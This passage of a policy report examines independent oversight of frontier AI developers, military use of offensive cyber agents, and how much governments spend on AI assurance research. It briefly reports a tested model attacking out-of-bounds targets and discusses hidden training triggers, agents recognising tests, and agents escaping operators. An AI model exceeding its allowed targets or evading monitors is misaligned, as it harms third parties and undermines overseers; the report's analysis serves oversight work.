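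Five days later, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). It assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals nobody intended) was low. METR tentatively agreed with the conclusion but not with much of the support for it. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought. Someone who read only the company's report might have attributed the low risk to the safeguards rather than to the models' limited capability, which will not last as the models improve.

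In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made the limits of the arrangement clearer. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

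That makes METR's independence more important, and Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too little. It shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies, as METR has disclosed. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. The October review is fairly good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic in public. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR could do little except complain if Anthropic ended the arrangement, whereas a bank examiner's powers come from the law.

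OpenAI's scheme, announced in November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

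OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage employees who have information that is awkward for the company. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Apollo secured the right to describe the limits on its work publicly, so readers can at least judge how far to trust a report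 that finds no problems.

Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent external auditors or evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says OpenAI's scheme plausibly meets the accord but falls short of Altman's promise. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to audit against.

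These schemes examine what companies do with their own models, and none of them places evaluators inside a military unit. If the commander's agent uses Claude, METR's doubts about Claude are a useful warning. But METR will not have tested the agent with the army's tools and instructions on a copy of the enemy's network. Nor can the commander rely on the supplier to refuse a bad use, because the Pentagon's January strategy calls for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. For now, the best available second reviewer is probably a security-cleared test team from another command that has its own test range and budget and reports to someone above the commander.

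### Legal review of new weapons

Many armed forces must also check whether their weapons are legal. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews.

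A reviewing lawyer asks, among other things, whether troops can direct the weapon at a specific military target and whether they can limit its effects. For the commander's agent, the answers depend on how often it enters the wrong server, so the lawyer needs the same evidence as the official who authorises the mission. If that evidence is weak, the legal opinion will also be weak. An update that changes the agent's behaviour can also make the opinion outdated.

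Article 36 doesn't require a state to use outside reviewers or publish the result, so in practice a government's own lawyers check its weapons. Hacking agents may get less scrutiny than missiles. Many lawyers would not regard copying a schedule as an attack in the legal sense, though breaking a hospital's server might be one. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which adds a review by senior officials, excludes cyber capabilities.

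### What states could check about each other

Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks are about physical weapons, so they will probably leave out agents like the commander's.

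Even a binding rule has limited value if no state can tell whether the others are following it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines which AI agreements states could check. It uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread training across many small data centres and that armed forces would use AI for secret work.

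States cannot yet verify rules about the computing inside data centres, but Harack and colleagues think they could after about five years of serious effort. Advanced AI depends on specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. Under one proposal, states would install simple verification devices in data centres and build a shared facility, inspected by both sides, to check sensitive computations without revealing their contents.

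Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons much lower, as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years' work. Suppose a treaty bans drones from choosing human targets without an operator's approval. Satellite photographs of a drone can't show which software it runs. An inspector who examined that software would learn how to defeat the drone, so its owner has a strong reason to refuse the inspection. Even if the owner agreed, the owner could load different software after the inspector left.

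The commander's agent would be even harder to verify, because it is only a file. An inspector could confirm that one copy had an address filter and a timer, but could not rule out other copies without them. States may have more success with rules about the large data centres that train such agents, although those rules would do little to control how an army uses an agent once it has a copy.

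## How much is spent on assurance research

Some rows in the commander's table would still have weak evidence even with honest staff and an independent reviewer, because nobody has a method for producing the missing evidence. For example, no test can yet show that training left no hidden trigger in a large model. Better methods require research, but governments do not publish their total spending on it. Anyone who wants a total has to add up scattered budget lines, and the result depends mostly on which lines they include.

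### What to count

Suppose the Army pays a company $3 million to run an attack agent 500 times on a cyber range. If the company reports only how often the agent failed, it has tested one product. If it also works out how to predict failures on a real network from failures on a range, that part of the work is assurance research, because later programmes can use the method too. The contract might not show how much of the $3 million was for that part.

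A sensible rule is to count research into reusable ways of testing, checking, monitoring or containing AI systems, if those methods could apply to an offensive system. This excludes tests of single products. It also excludes general security research, such as work on better encryption, even though a defence ministry's AI agents would benefit from it.

Other counting rules give very different totals. For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for the centre that tests frontier models, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The total would be at least $55 million if all AI measurement counted, and at most $10 million if only work on frontier models did. It might be zero if only military systems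 counted, since the centre's published tests cover commercial and open-weight models. If product testing counted too, all these sums would be small compared with the cut to the Pentagon's test office, which Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

### One centre, five figures

Budget figures also differ in what they measure. The president requests money from Congress. An authorisation is Congress's permission to fund something up to a stated amount, but the money comes from a separate law, an appropriation. The agency then makes awards, and the recipients spend the money over months or years. A ceiling is the most that a contract or a law allows, and actual spending can be far lower.

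Five different figures for the NIST centre are in circulation, and each is correct for something:

- $10 million is the most that Congress allowed it for fiscal 2026. A letter from House members, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), gives the same amount.
- $11.0 million is the starting point that NIST uses for its next request, as Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, present it.
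- $15 million is what the centre had available in fiscal 2026 by the reckoning of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the centre to grow. It adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.
- $20 million is the annual amount that a House bill would authorise from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).
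- $28.0 million is the administration's request for fiscal 2027. (The Institute for Progress puts it at $27 million.)

None of these figures is the amount the centre actually spent. A writer can make the centre look well funded by quoting the last figure or underfunded by quoting the first, so any figure needs a label saying what it measures.

The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 people and no computing, and the requested amount would pay for 80 people. But the request is part of a plan to cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House's version would cut them slightly further, to $725.4 million. The centre could therefore gain staff while NIST's laboratories lose measurement experts.

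The public also sees less of the research this money funds. By November 2026 the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more money, but a larger budget would do little for a supplier or an allied army that needs the same evidence if the centre's results stay private.

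### AI Forge

The American programme closest to the subject is AI Forge, which pays universities to work on the reliability of AI for national security. It began with a recommendation in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. DARPA leads it, with the National Science Foundation as co-leader, and the NIST centre works closely with both. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, lists ten more government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and Cyber Command.

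A workshop in January 2026 brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. It produced a list of 15 research challenges, which DARPA published in June as *AI Forge*. The challenges cover interpretability, control (making a system do what its operators intend) and adversarial robustness (keeping it working under attack).

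| Area | Challenge | What researchers are asked to make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causal methods at scale | Finding which internal mechanism caused a decision, and predicting how it will behave under stress |
| | Long-horizon failures | Tracing a failure to something that happened many steps earlier, without seeing inside the model |
| | Automated explanations | Producing explanations without an expert, and checking that they are true |
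| | Agents | Reconstructing why an agent took a whole series of actions |
| | Scientific discovery | Judging results from AI that knows more than the human experts |
| Control | Steerability | Building models that recognise when they are unsure and ask a person |
| | Provenance | Keeping a verifiable record of every component, including those that AI wrote |
| | Sandboxing | Containing an untrustworthy agent without making it useless |
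| | Run-time control | Correcting or pausing an agent in the middle of a task |
| | Predictive evaluation | Making test results predict behaviour in use, even if the agent recognises tests |
| Robustness | Compromised training data | Limiting the harm from poisoned data that nobody has found |
| | Adaptive attackers | Resisting attackers, including AI systems, that probe and adjust |
| | Groups of agents | Keeping a group working after an enemy takes over some of its members |
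| | Continual learning | Letting a system learn in the field without letting an enemy teach it |
| | Benchmarks | Measuring resistance to attack well enough to support certification |

This is a good list for someone in the commander's position. The challenges on training data and adaptive attackers address two of the weakest claims in the convoy case, about hidden triggers and planted text. DARPA also accepts that nobody can guarantee clean data for a model trained on much of the internet, so it asks for ways to limit the effect of bad data, such as a provable limit on how much any small part of the data can influence the model.

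Other weaknesses in the case would remain even if every project succeeded. For example, a sandbox can't stop a permitted enemy server from relaying the agent's commands. The challenge on groups of agents covers members that an enemy has taken over, but not two allied services whose agents mistake each other for defenders.

Two of the 15 challenges are borderline under the counting rule, so a strict count might include 13 and a generous one all 15. One is about judging AI-generated science, which is useful work but mostly has little to do with attack. The other is about continual learning. DARPA takes the position that the benefits of learning in the field outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make it secure. Success would let armies use a kind of system that they might otherwise avoid. This is an example of capability spillover, where assurance research makes systems more powerful as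 well as safer.

DARPA revises the list every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* describes the second cycle's list, which has nine challenges and a fourth area called AI assurance. One of the two assurance challenges is to verify scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise. The other is to maintain "defensible mission assurance over time", which means being able to justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change. The commander's staff would need to do this whenever a supplier updated the model or an address passed to a new owner.

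The new area partly relabels existing work. The first list already had a challenge on judging AI-generated science, under interpretability, and one on evidence for mission assurance, under control. Counting only challenges listed under "assurance" would show a rise from none of 15 to two of nine, though much of the research was already in the first list. The second list has no challenge devoted to poisoned training data, so a team that wants to look for hidden triggers would have to apply under a broader heading.

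### What AI Forge has paid for so far

In June 2026, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) invited universities to describe their abilities and interests, but did not ask for research proposals. It said projects would cost $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year, and that DARPA expected to make several awards each year. DARPA received nearly 130 responses. Each university could send only one, so the number is a fair measure of how many institutions are interested.

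Riverside Research, a non-profit, manages the competition. A university submits a five-page abstract on a single challenge, and a governing council chooses which teams may present in person and which of those get an award. In the first cycle, a team could request up to $1.5 million, half the maximum DARPA had advertised.

That limit covered salaries, travel and overheads but not computing, so the full cost of a project could be much higher. At the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on the Zero Energy range, 10,000 runs would cost $1.7 million, more than the whole cash award. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a set of slides from August by the programme's manager, shows the forum bringing together government funding with computing and credits for using frontier models. This support makes the research possible, but it won't appear in a tally of awards. If the credits come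 from the companies whose models the researchers are examining, the researchers also depend on those companies' goodwill.

GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects in late August. The first cycle has since closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, but no awards were public by early December 2026. So no money is known to have reached researchers, although the published range goes up to $3 million or more per project.

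Even if funding were awarded promptly, the research would produce results slowly compared with the pace of the field. A team that spends a year studying the quirks of one model may describe them accurately, but by then nobody may be using that model. Methods that also work on the next model are much more valuable, and a governing council could reasonably require teams to try their methods on at least two models.

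The rules on who may take part also involve compromises. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Federally funded research centres, such as those MITRE runs, cannot participate, although they employ many of the people with both technical skill and security clearances. Teams should release their work under permissive open-source licences, which lets every programme use a new method and outsiders find its mistakes, but also lets enemies read the work.

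### A rough American total

The other public budget lines are small or hard to categorize. CLARA, DARPA's effort to build AI whose reasoning comes with proofs, offers awards of up to $2 million. BAE Systems has a $3.9 million contract under SABER, a program in which a red team attacks military AI in realistic conditions. Cyber Command asked for $5 million for AI in fiscal 2026.

Estimating an annual total from these figures requires guessing how many awards DARPA will make. The last column of the table uses round numbers for that guess.

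| Line | Published figure | Kind of figure | Rough amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | $1.5 million per project in the first cycle | Cap on an award | $15 million, if there are ten projects |
| CLARA | $2 million per award | Ceiling | $20 million, if there are twenty awards over two years |
| SABER | $3.9 million to BAE Systems | Contract | $20 million, if there are ten of that size over two years |
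| NIST centre | $10 million for fiscal 2026 | Ceiling on an appropriation | $15 million, including the loan |
| NIST's other AI research | At least $45 million for fiscal 2026 | Appropriation | Left out as too general |
| Cyber Command's AI line | $5 million for fiscal 2026 | Request | Left out because the share for assurance is unknown |

The total is about $70 million a year. It would be about $43 million with half as many DARPA awards and about $125 million with twice as many. Including the rest of NIST's AI research would add at least $45 million to any of these totals. Open federal spending is probably in the tens of millions or low hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but AI Forge's part is still only planned.

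The increase requested for the NIST centre in fiscal 2027 would add $17 million, about a quarter of the estimated total. NIST's June figures for the House bill do not show how much of the increase the House accepted.

### Britain, Europe, private money and China

The Associated Press puts the $10 million for the US centre at NIST at about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget, which implies that the British institute has around $80 million a year. Much of that pays for testing particular models, so a strict count of research spending would be lower. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, set aside £59 million over several years for Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems. Defence laboratories such as Dstl do some of the most relevant work, but the public can't easily separate its cost from that of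 other defence research.

The European Union's publicly known spending is smaller and mostly civilian. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office offered about €9 million for outside help in assessing general-purpose AI models for risks including offensive cyber capability. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it gives regulators no reason to pay for research on a military commander's AI agent.

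Philanthropists have supported a good deal of research on the safety of general models. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical work in 2025, more than half the rough US total. Some of this research helps with military systems, because a method for finding hidden triggers in a chatbot should also work on an attack agent built on the same model. But a charity can't easily pay for tests that require classified information about an enemy's network.

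AI companies may spend more than all of these, but they do not publish comparable accounts. Their research spending is also hard to separate from product testing, because engineers who red-team a company's next model may develop a reusable method while doing so. Pledges are not a reliable guide to what companies spend. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very capable AI. It dissolved the team the following year, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that share.

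Companies that sell assurance form a separate market, and the best official count of them is for Britain. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimated that 524 companies in Britain supplied AI assurance, employed about 12,600 people and added about £1 billion a year to the economy. Only 84 of them specialised in it. The £1 billion measures the value of services, and most customers use these to check civilian products against rules on privacy, fairness or safety. Only a small part of this work is research, and probably even less of it involves offensive systems, so the £1 billion should not be added to the figures above.

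China's spending on assurance research is unknown. Its government publishes a total defence budget, about 1.78 trillion yuan in 2025, but does not say how much the armed forces spend on testing AI. Chinese universities and companies publish research on the safety of AI models, so China does spend something. The missing figure is not evidence that China is careless or that it is ahead of the United States.

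### Compared with spending on the capabilities

Each of the Pentagon's four 2025 contracts with AI companies has a ceiling of $200 million, about 51 times the value of BAE Systems' SABER contract. But the SABER figure is an award, and the Pentagon may order much less than the ceiling from any of the AI companies. Their contracts also pay for uses far removed from attack, and could pay for some assurance.

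The largest recent request is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over the Pentagon's programme for buying large numbers of cheap drones. PureSource News reports a request of $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, up from $225.9 million in 2026. Only about $1 billion of it is in the ordinary budget. The rest is "mandatory" funding, which depends on a separate budget bill, and the group would have up to five years to commit it. Mandatory funding makes up $350 billion of the $1.45 trillion defence request, according to the Pentagon's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a further request for computing.

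The choice of figure for capability changes the ratio enormously, even when the figure for assurance research stays at $70 million.

| Spending on capability | Amount | Dollars per dollar of assurance research |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI contracts of 2025, at their ceilings | $800 million | 11 |
| Autonomous warfare group, ordinary budget only | $1 billion | 14 |
| Autonomous warfare group, whole request spread over five years | $10.9 billion a year | 156 |
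| Autonomous warfare group, whole request in one year | $54.6 billion | 780 |

An advocate could cite a budget document to put the ratio of capability spending to assurance research spending at 780, and a sceptic could cite one to put it at 11. Using the low estimate of assurance research instead of the high one also triples the ratio. The only conclusion that holds under all these choices is that the United States plans to spend at least several times as much on the capabilities as it openly spends on new ways to judge them.

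Cyber Command's budget is closer to the commander's situation, but it doesn't show how much is spent on assurance research either. Its $5 million AI line was 0.4% of a research request of about $1.3 billion. The line was for AI in general, so 0.4% can't be the share spent on making AI safe, although people sometimes quote figures like this that way. It may not be the share spent on AI either, since other parts of the $1.3 billion may pay for tools that contain AI under a different name.

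### What the ratios leave out

Secret budgets are the most obvious omission. Intelligence agencies and military cyber units have good reasons to study how AI agents fail, and little of that work would appear in public. These organizations also build capabilities in secret, so the omission affects both sides of the ratio. Outsiders can't tell which side would grow more if the secret budgets were included.

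Assurance spending can also be hidden in the budgets of the systems themselves. If the autonomous warfare group buys a drone for $50,000, the price may include the developer's tests, a geographic limit and a proof about its flight software. A programme that builds these in from the start could appear to spend less on assurance than one that buys a carelessly built drone and pays a separate team to study its faults.

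There is also no reason to expect the two kinds of spending to rise together. An army that buys 100,000 drones instead of 1,000 pays for a hundred times as many motors, but developing a good method for testing their recognition software costs about the same. The same problem affects comparisons between countries. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its centre if it devoted the same share of government spending to it as Britain does. But testing GPT-6.2 Astra costs no more in a country with a larger government, so Britain's share is a poor guide to how much the United States needs to spend. The $850 million figure also looks too high, because US federal spending is roughly four times total British government spending, and four times Britain's $80 million is $320 million.

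The think tank's other calculation is more useful because it starts from the tasks that the administration has given the NIST centre, so an official who finds the total too high can identify a task to drop. The think tank estimated the staff needed for each task, then added support, contractors and computing. A minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, close to the fiscal 2027 request, and a version able to do every task would cost $84 million.

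Some of the estimates look low. Under this method, the computing budget is 8% of staff and overhead costs, or just under $6 million in the $84 million version. A series of 30,000 runs on a range like Zero Energy would cost about $5 million, so the centre could afford only one such study a year, for one version of one model. It would also have to pay for harder ranges as models improved.

More money would also help with some of the commander's problems more than others. The staff could buy more range layouts, more red-team hours and a faster check on who owns an address, and they could predict roughly what each would cost. They couldn't predict the cost of solving the problem of hidden triggers, because nobody knows which line of research will work. DARPA calls its list of challenges "underfunded and under-explored", and that may be right, but it gives no figure for current spending or for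 what would be enough. The number of promising ideas and of people able to pursue them matters at least as much as funding. AI Forge's first competition should provide some evidence on both once DARPA says how many good proposals it had to turn down.

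## Whether the public should pay

Research such as the search for hidden triggers needs funding, which could come from taxpayers, the companies that build the models, or charities.

Three organisations have argued for US government money. They are Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group; DARPA; and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. None of them sets out the whole argument in steps, but together their claims amount to this:

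1. A good method for checking AI systems benefits many people who did not pay for it.
2. AI companies race one another on capability, so they spend too little on such methods.
3. Armed forces need some methods that have no commercial market.
4. Armed forces and spy agencies use AI in secret, so outside researchers cannot study its failures by themselves.
5. Therefore, the government should pay for the research.

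ARI's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* calls assurance science "a collective good". It blames the AI race on market pressure, rivalry between executives and competition between countries, and warns that failures inside intelligence agencies are unlikely to face public scrutiny. DARPA says that private industry neglects assurance problems because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, written for IAPS, Kraprayoon (2025) expects companies to fix failures that lose them customers, such as a chatbot that gives bad advice, but to neglect costly basic research.

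ARI, DARPA and IAPS all have an interest in whether the public pays. ARI is campaigning for a bill that would provide some of the money, and DARPA would spend much of it. IAPS (2025) states that it accepts no funding that could compromise its research, but it recommends grants and fellowships for its own field. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they give all three little reason to look for a way to manage without public money.

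### How well the premises hold up

Suppose a reliable test for hidden triggers would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $3 million to each of six AI companies. The test would be worth $18 million to them together, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $7 million, so each waits for another to pay. Economists call this a public-good problem, and it arises for any method that works only if people publish it. But the six companies could split the cost at about $1.7 million each, and they already have an industry body that could arrange this. Sharing the cost gets harder when much of the benefit goes to armies and hospitals that aren't members.

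A weaker version of ARI's premise about racing is true. Anthropic has paid for research on interpretability and formal verification, so companies do spend something. But for security, they probably spend less than the research is worth to everyone. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calls the industry's weak protection against hostile states "a clear market failure". A company that loses a model's weights to a foreign army suffers only part of the resulting damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the theft.

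One forecast cited by advocates of public funding is awkward for their case. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a briefing for the British government, cited a forecast by the investment firm Juniper Ventures that the world market for AI assurance technology would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. The market would have to more than double every year. If investors believed that, they would be eager to fund the research themselves. The forecast is probably much too high. The briefing used it to argue for a public push to get the market started, because companies did not yet know what regulators would demand or what customers would buy. That reasoning supports clear rules and temporary help, which is less than the five-step argument concludes. Still, a market in audits and monitoring software could grow quickly even if nobody paid for the basic science.

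Civilian customers will help pay for some of what a military commander needs from an AI agent. Banks and software companies, for example, also want agents that ignore instructions planted in a file. Very few civilian customers need an agent that stays within its limits for three days without contact. But armed forces buy many things that have no civilian market, such as torpedoes, and contractors develop them because the armed forces pay. Weak civilian demand therefore shows that the defence ministry has to pay somehow, but not that research grants are the right way to do it.

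Secrecy is an obstacle that money alone won't remove. A university team with a large grant but no security clearance still can't read the logs of a failed mission. So the fourth premise is an argument for giving researchers access, or for building unclassified imitations of secret systems, and only the government can do either.

The argument for public funding works well for basic methods that many organisations would use but no company could profit from alone. It is weaker for testing particular products. Even if companies spend too little, it doesn't follow that the public should pay, because a government could instead tax the companies or order them to spend more.

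### Whether public money replaces private money

A grant achieves little if companies respond by cutting their own research. Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, has argued for decades that government funding for science displaces private funding. ARI disagrees and cites the US National Institutes of Health, whose funding it says increased patenting without crowding out private investment. Medicine is a favourable example for ARI because companies can sell the drugs that basic research leads to, and defence is a closer comparison for these tools.

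The effect of public research funding on private research is hard to measure because governments tend to fund industries that are already growing. If public and private research rise together, the growth may have caused both. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, dealt with this by using changes in defence research budgets. Countries make these changes mostly for reasons of war and politics, which have little to do with the prospects of a particular industry, such as chemicals. They used the changes to predict each industry's defence research funding, then checked whether private research moved in the same direction. Their data covered industries across the rich countries of the OECD and individual firms in France.

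Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5–6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. ITIF (2019), a technology think tank, reports a figure of 4.3% for defence research from the same study. The final version of the study appeared in a leading economics journal in 2025.

The dollar value of these percentages depends on how much companies already spend. Suppose the government spends $100 million on research in an industry and companies spend $400 million. If the government adds $10 million, companies add 5–6% of $400 million, or $20–24 million. If companies had been spending only $50 million, they would add $2.5–3 million. It is not possible to say how many private dollars a public dollar would attract to assurance research, because nobody knows how much companies spend on it.

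The results are also averages over industries that mostly had plenty of engineers to hire. If only a few hundred people can do good interpretability research, a new grant may just move ten of them from a company to a university. That could still be worthwhile, because a university is more likely to publish, but the total amount of research would hardly change.

Moretti and colleagues also found that publicly funded research in one country increased private research in the same industry abroad. For most weapons research, a defence ministry would regard that as a leak. This matters less for assurance tools, because everyone is better off if an enemy's AI agents also avoid hospitals.

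How the government pays also seems to matter. The US Air Force's research programme for small companies ran two kinds of competition side by side for a time. In conventional competitions, the Air Force specified the product it wanted, and in open ones, companies suggested ideas. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared companies that scored just above and just below the cut-off for an award within each competition. Such companies are nearly equal in quality, so a later difference between them is probably due to the money. Open awards led to more commercial innovation and more military use of the technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology and increased lock-in, where the same companies keep winning awards from the same programme.

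This suggests that a funder should describe the problem and leave the method open, roughly as AI Forge does with its list of challenges. Neither study shows that public money makes weapons safer, because they measured research, productivity and adoption. An army can adopt a new technology quickly without good evidence about it.

### Let the developers pay

Many people think that whoever creates a risk should pay to control it. Drug companies pay for clinical trials, and they have to earn that money back even when a drug is expensive to prove safe. If AI developers had to pay for assurance, they would have a reason to build systems that are cheap to check. They would have less reason to do so if they expected taxpayers to cover the cost.

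*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, 2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that AI companies pay a fee to support accredited outside auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 it was one of three serious bills that would set up a federal testing regime for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

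These measures would make companies pay for audits of their own models, which is fair. But auditors can only use methods that exist. If nobody has a method for finding hidden triggers, a law that requires every company to hire an auditor won't uncover them. Drug companies pay for their own trials, but governments fund much of the basic biology research that helps them decide what to test.

Accepting the objection would also change less for weapons than it seems, because the taxpayer funds the work either way. If a contractor has to spend $3 million on assurance for the commander's agent, it adds $3 million to the price the army pays. The choice mostly affects who controls the research, since the contractor may then own the results and can keep them from the next programme.

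A related complaint is that subsidies reward the companies that create the risk. The leading AI companies can raise far more money than any research agency has. If a grant pays for computing and access to frontier models, part of it goes to those companies, and if the research succeeds, they can sell to customers who would not have trusted them before. Under the consortium that Kraprayoon proposes, companies would contribute access and computing. In return, publicly funded researchers would work on their problems, and the companies would keep full commercial rights to the results.

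No prominent critic seems to have made this complaint about AI Forge or the prize bill in particular. A government could respond to it by paying universities instead of companies, requiring publication so that rivals benefit equally, and making free access to models a condition of taking part. It could also fund a different kind of AI. The New Lines Institute (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, wants federal bodies to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in systems that combine learning with written rules, because it thinks machine learning alone is not becoming reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. The companies would still gain from any research that made AI more trustworthy, just as carmakers gain from better roads.

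### Stronger weapons and easier approvals

A commander who doesn't trust an agent may not use it. Assurance research removes that obstacle, and its supporters intend it to, so capability spillover is part of the purpose. ARI wants the science "necessary to allow for the widespread adoption of high-risk AI applications". DARPA hopes that AI Forge will speed up adoption by federal agencies. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, welcomed the programme as a way to get alignment research into "government and military applications".

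Public funding for assurance tools could leave outsiders worse off even if every system became safer. Suppose an army uses an AI agent for 100 missions a year and 2% of them harm a third party, so two missions do harm. Better assurance cuts the rate to 1%, but the army now trusts the agent and runs 400 missions, so four do harm. Nobody has good data on how much armies increase their use of a system when it becomes more reliable, so the example shows only that the total number of harmful missions can rise.

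Some research also strengthens an agent directly. According to the 2026 paper on highly autonomous cyber agents, operators want to fix the weaknesses that would let an enemy hijack their agent, but defenders may need those weaknesses to stop an agent that has escaped its operators.

The best reply is that armies already have the capability and will use it. Refusing to study how attack agents fail would not have stopped anyone from planning ECHOTRIBBLE. This reply is persuasive for agents that an army would launch anyway, but much less so for agents that it would not have used without the research. Funders can also choose among projects. Methods for finding hidden triggers, or for predicting real failures from tests, can give a commander a reason to cancel a launch, while methods that make an agent follow complicated orders more faithfully mostly give reasons to go ahead. If public money is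 limited, the first kind should have priority.

Critics could go further and say that some systems, such as a weapon that selects human targets without a person's approval, should not exist however well they perform. Once a government funds research on how to certify such a weapon, officials may treat the decision to build it as already made. A certificate would also help officials answer critics, since a "tested" weapon is easier to defend than an untested one.

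Named critics who direct this argument at research funding are hard to find. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute comes closest. She told DefenseScoop that the commercial models the Pentagon was buying would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military uses, and that they pose a greater security threat than purpose-built models. But she objected that the Pentagon had skipped the assessment, which is a reason for more and better assessment.

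Evidence can also undermine a system's legitimacy. The UK institute's report that GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets makes a launch harder to defend. Without such tests, opponents of the weapon would have only suspicions. The danger that testing will legitimise a weapon is greatest when a programme can produce only approvals, so funders should require teams to publish failures wherever secrecy allows. Even then, legislators and treaty negotiators have to decide whether an army ought to have a weapon that works as intended, because no test can determine that.

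### Evaluators who depend on their funders

An evaluator that gets most of its income from one source has a reason to keep that source happy. Garcia and Siegel Singh object that companies currently test their own models or choose who tests them. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one.

Public money reduces evaluators' dependence on AI companies but makes them dependent on the government. This is a serious problem for military systems, since the Pentagon would be funding the people whose methods are used to evaluate its own agents. A clearinghouse might also face political pressure. Garcia and Siegel Singh think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president.

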